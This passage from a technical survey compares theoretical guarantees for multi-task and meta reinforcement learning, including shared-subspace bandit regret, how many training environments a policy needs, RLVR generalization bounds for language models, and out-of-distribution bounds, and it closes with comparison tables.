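| Learner | Total regret | Tasks needed to beat separate learning |
|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | $nd\sqrt m$ | |
| Known subspace | $nk\sqrt m$ | 1 |
| Qin and colleagues, diverse tasks | $nk\sqrt m+dk\sqrt{nm}$ | About 120 |
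| Duong, any tasks in the subspace | $nk\sqrt m+(nm)^{2/3}dk^{1/3}+nd^2+mkd$ | About 48,000 |
| Lower bound for every learner | $nk\sqrt m+d\sqrt{knm}$ | About 12 |

When n = k, the second term of the lower bound equals the regret of learning each task separately. This is also the threshold at which shared linear features began to save parameters in regression. Nobody has shown that the gap between 120 and 48,000 tasks is necessary. Duong suspects that some of the extra regret comes from making no assumption about diversity.

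The exact algorithm is also impractical because it requires about 11³⁰ candidate subspaces for d = 10 and k = 3. A version with 100,000 random candidates still had lower regret than both separate learning and Qin and colleagues' method in a simulation of 4,000 tasks, which introduced a second direction at task 2,501 and a third at task 3,501.

A learner that plays all n tasks at the same time doesn't have to choose which ones to explore. In this setting, when the tasks are diverse, the algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation* (2022) matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The paper also treats tasks in sequence, but Duong points out that the proof for that case uses an inequality that does not hold in general. *Multi-task Representation Learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cella and Pacreau, 2022) also learns the tasks jointly.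 Its method penalises weight vectors that span many directions, so it does not require k as an input. Its regret is of order $n\sqrt{km}+\sqrt{dknm}$, compared with $n\sqrt{dm}$ for learning each task separately in the same setting.

Tasks can share a prior instead of an exact subspace. Bilaj and colleagues studied i.i.d. weight vectors that vary strongly in k directions and weakly in the others. According to Duong, the regret bound of Bilaj and colleagues can be as large as the bound for learning each task separately.

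*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, by Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, gives a guarantee for MDP tasks that arrive in any order. Each policy's parameters combine vectors from a shared set and must satisfy safety limits, for example on the force in a robot's joints. Total regret over R rounds grows like $\sqrt R$, so the average per round goes to zero. But regret is measured against the best fixed parameters of this form, which may be far from the best policies. The analysis also assumes that the learner sees its whole loss function after each round, so it doesn't address exploration.

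### How many training environments a policy needs

A robot trained in simulation may have to work in a new building without any further learning. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, study this problem for MDPs drawn independently from one distribution. To find a policy whose average reward over the distribution is within ε of the best possible for a single policy, a learner needs a number of training MDPs of order

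$$\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is a covering number of the set of policies. For smooth policies with W parameters, this is of order W/ε² up to logarithms, as in Baxter's theorem. With a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, it comes to 100 million environments, whereas the agents in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* needed at most about 10,000 levels.

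The best single policy can still perform poorly. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1 in half of all environments and the right button does in the other half. A policy that must choose without trying either button gets 0.5 on average, while the best policy for each environment gets 1. Ye and colleagues use environments whose best actions conflict to prove that no amount of training can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in each new environment unless the learner can interact with that environment first.

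When the learner can interact with a new environment, the algorithm first uses training to collect a small set of policies that includes a good one for almost every environment. In the new environment, it tries the policy with the highest predicted reward and drops it if the actual reward falls short. Regret over m episodes is of order $\sqrt{cm}$ up to logarithmic factors, where c is the smallest number of environments with a combined probability of at least $1-1/\sqrt m$. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence on c is necessary in the worst case. With c = 10 and 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a regret of about 316. Collecting the policies takes on the order of cm training environments, or 100,000 in this example.

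The benefit of training can fade over a long deployment. Ye and colleagues construct a continuous range of environments in which even exact knowledge of the distribution lowers regret by at most a factor of 16 as m grows. The learner's prior knowledge is fixed, but it needs more and more information to tell the true environment from ever closer neighbours, and it can get that information only from the environment itself. Mutti and Tamar can achieve slower-growing regret because their types are a minimum distance apart.

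The number of environments is not always the obstacle. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, let the learner sample environments for free and count only its queries within them. Their environments have identical transitions, and rewards that differ by at most order 1/T at each of the T steps in an episode. Each one is easy to solve alone, and one policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. Even so, finding a policy with a good average can take on the order of

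$$\min\{A^T,\,2^d\}$$

queries, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about 10¹⁵. Each environment is a tree of possible paths, and solving one does not help the learner find the path that is best in all of them.

The problem becomes tractable if one policy is nearly optimal from *every* state and all environments have the same deterministic transitions. The learner then builds its policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples fresh environments, tries every action in each, estimates the best reward obtainable from the resulting state, and keeps the action with the highest average. For this, Malik and colleagues need

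$$\frac{T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2TA}{\delta}$$

environments per step. With ten steps, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 74,000 per step, or 740,000 in total, regardless of the number of states.

### Learning from prompts and demonstrations

Language models also learn by reinforcement, for instance on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the training prompts as independent draws from a distribution, so each prompt plays the role of a task. Suppose there are n prompts with r generated answers each, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and b bits describe the change to the model's weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward on new prompts is below the training average by at most

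$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt r}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+2\ln b+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 prompts, 16 answers each, b = 100 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.08. Generating more answers to the same prompts can at most halve the bound obtained with one answer per prompt (r = 1), so it is no substitute for adding prompts.

To keep b small, Zhu and colleagues first train a model without tight limits on its size. They then train a second model to imitate it while changing very few parameters, and round those parameters. Only the final description counts towards the bound, however large the first model was. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the model before training.

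Robots often learn by copying human demonstrations. The bound in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) has a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated tasks and grows with how much information the demonstrator has about the task. Hiding some of that information from the demonstrator can therefore have a similar effect to adding tasks.

### When the test environment changes

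*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* keeps i.i.d. training tasks but draws the test tasks from a different distribution. Let P and Q be the distributions of training and test MDPs, θ the learned shared parameters and $\phi_i$ those adapted to task $M_i$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ. The expected drop in total reward from training to test tasks is at most

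$$\frac{\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nI(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}\right),$$

where I is mutual information, which measures how much the parameters depend on the particular training tasks. The KL term does not shrink as n grows. With γ = 0.9, total reward is at most 10, and a divergence of only 0.01 already allows a drop of 1.4. Small differences also add up, because the paper's bound on the divergence multiplies the largest difference in transitions and rewards by the number of steps.

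The divergence is infinite if training includes tasks that never occur in the test. The paper derives a separate bound for this case, where the learner trains on a broad set of tasks and later faces only some of them. This bound can get worse when the learner adds training tasks only weakly related to the later ones.

A guarantee can also do without any distribution over tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a distance between tasks such that any policy's reward differs by at most L times the distance. If a policy is within ε of optimal on every training task, its regret on a new task is at most

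$$\varepsilon+2L\times(\text{distance to the nearest training task}).$$

The factor of 2 appears because moving to the nearby task can raise the best achievable reward by L times the distance and lower the policy's reward by the same amount. A larger model can reduce ε but not the distance.

The number of training tasks needed to cover a space of tasks evenly grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a task, as covering numbers do. With ten quantities, each between 0 and 1, it takes about 9.8 million training tasks to ensure that every possible task is within 0.1 of one of them in every quantity. The theorem also assumes a small ε, but Malik and colleagues' example implies that finding a policy that works on all the training tasks can be intractable.

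The table shows which guarantees need i.i.d. tasks.

| Result | Needs i.i.d. tasks? | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Brunskill and Li; Liu and colleagues | Yes, in the first phase | A finite number of clearly different types |
| Mutti and Tamar | No | The learner knows every type exactly |
| Qin and colleagues | No | Every long enough run of tasks covers the subspace |
| Duong | No | One subspace of known dimension |
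| Bou Ammar and colleagues | No | The learner sees its full loss function after each round |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | A policy class or task distribution of limited complexity |
| Malik and colleagues, sufficient number of environments | Yes | One policy nearly optimal from every state, with shared deterministic transitions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, for prompts | A change to the model with a short description |
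| *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* | For training tasks only | A small divergence between training and test tasks |
| *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | No | A training task close to the new one |
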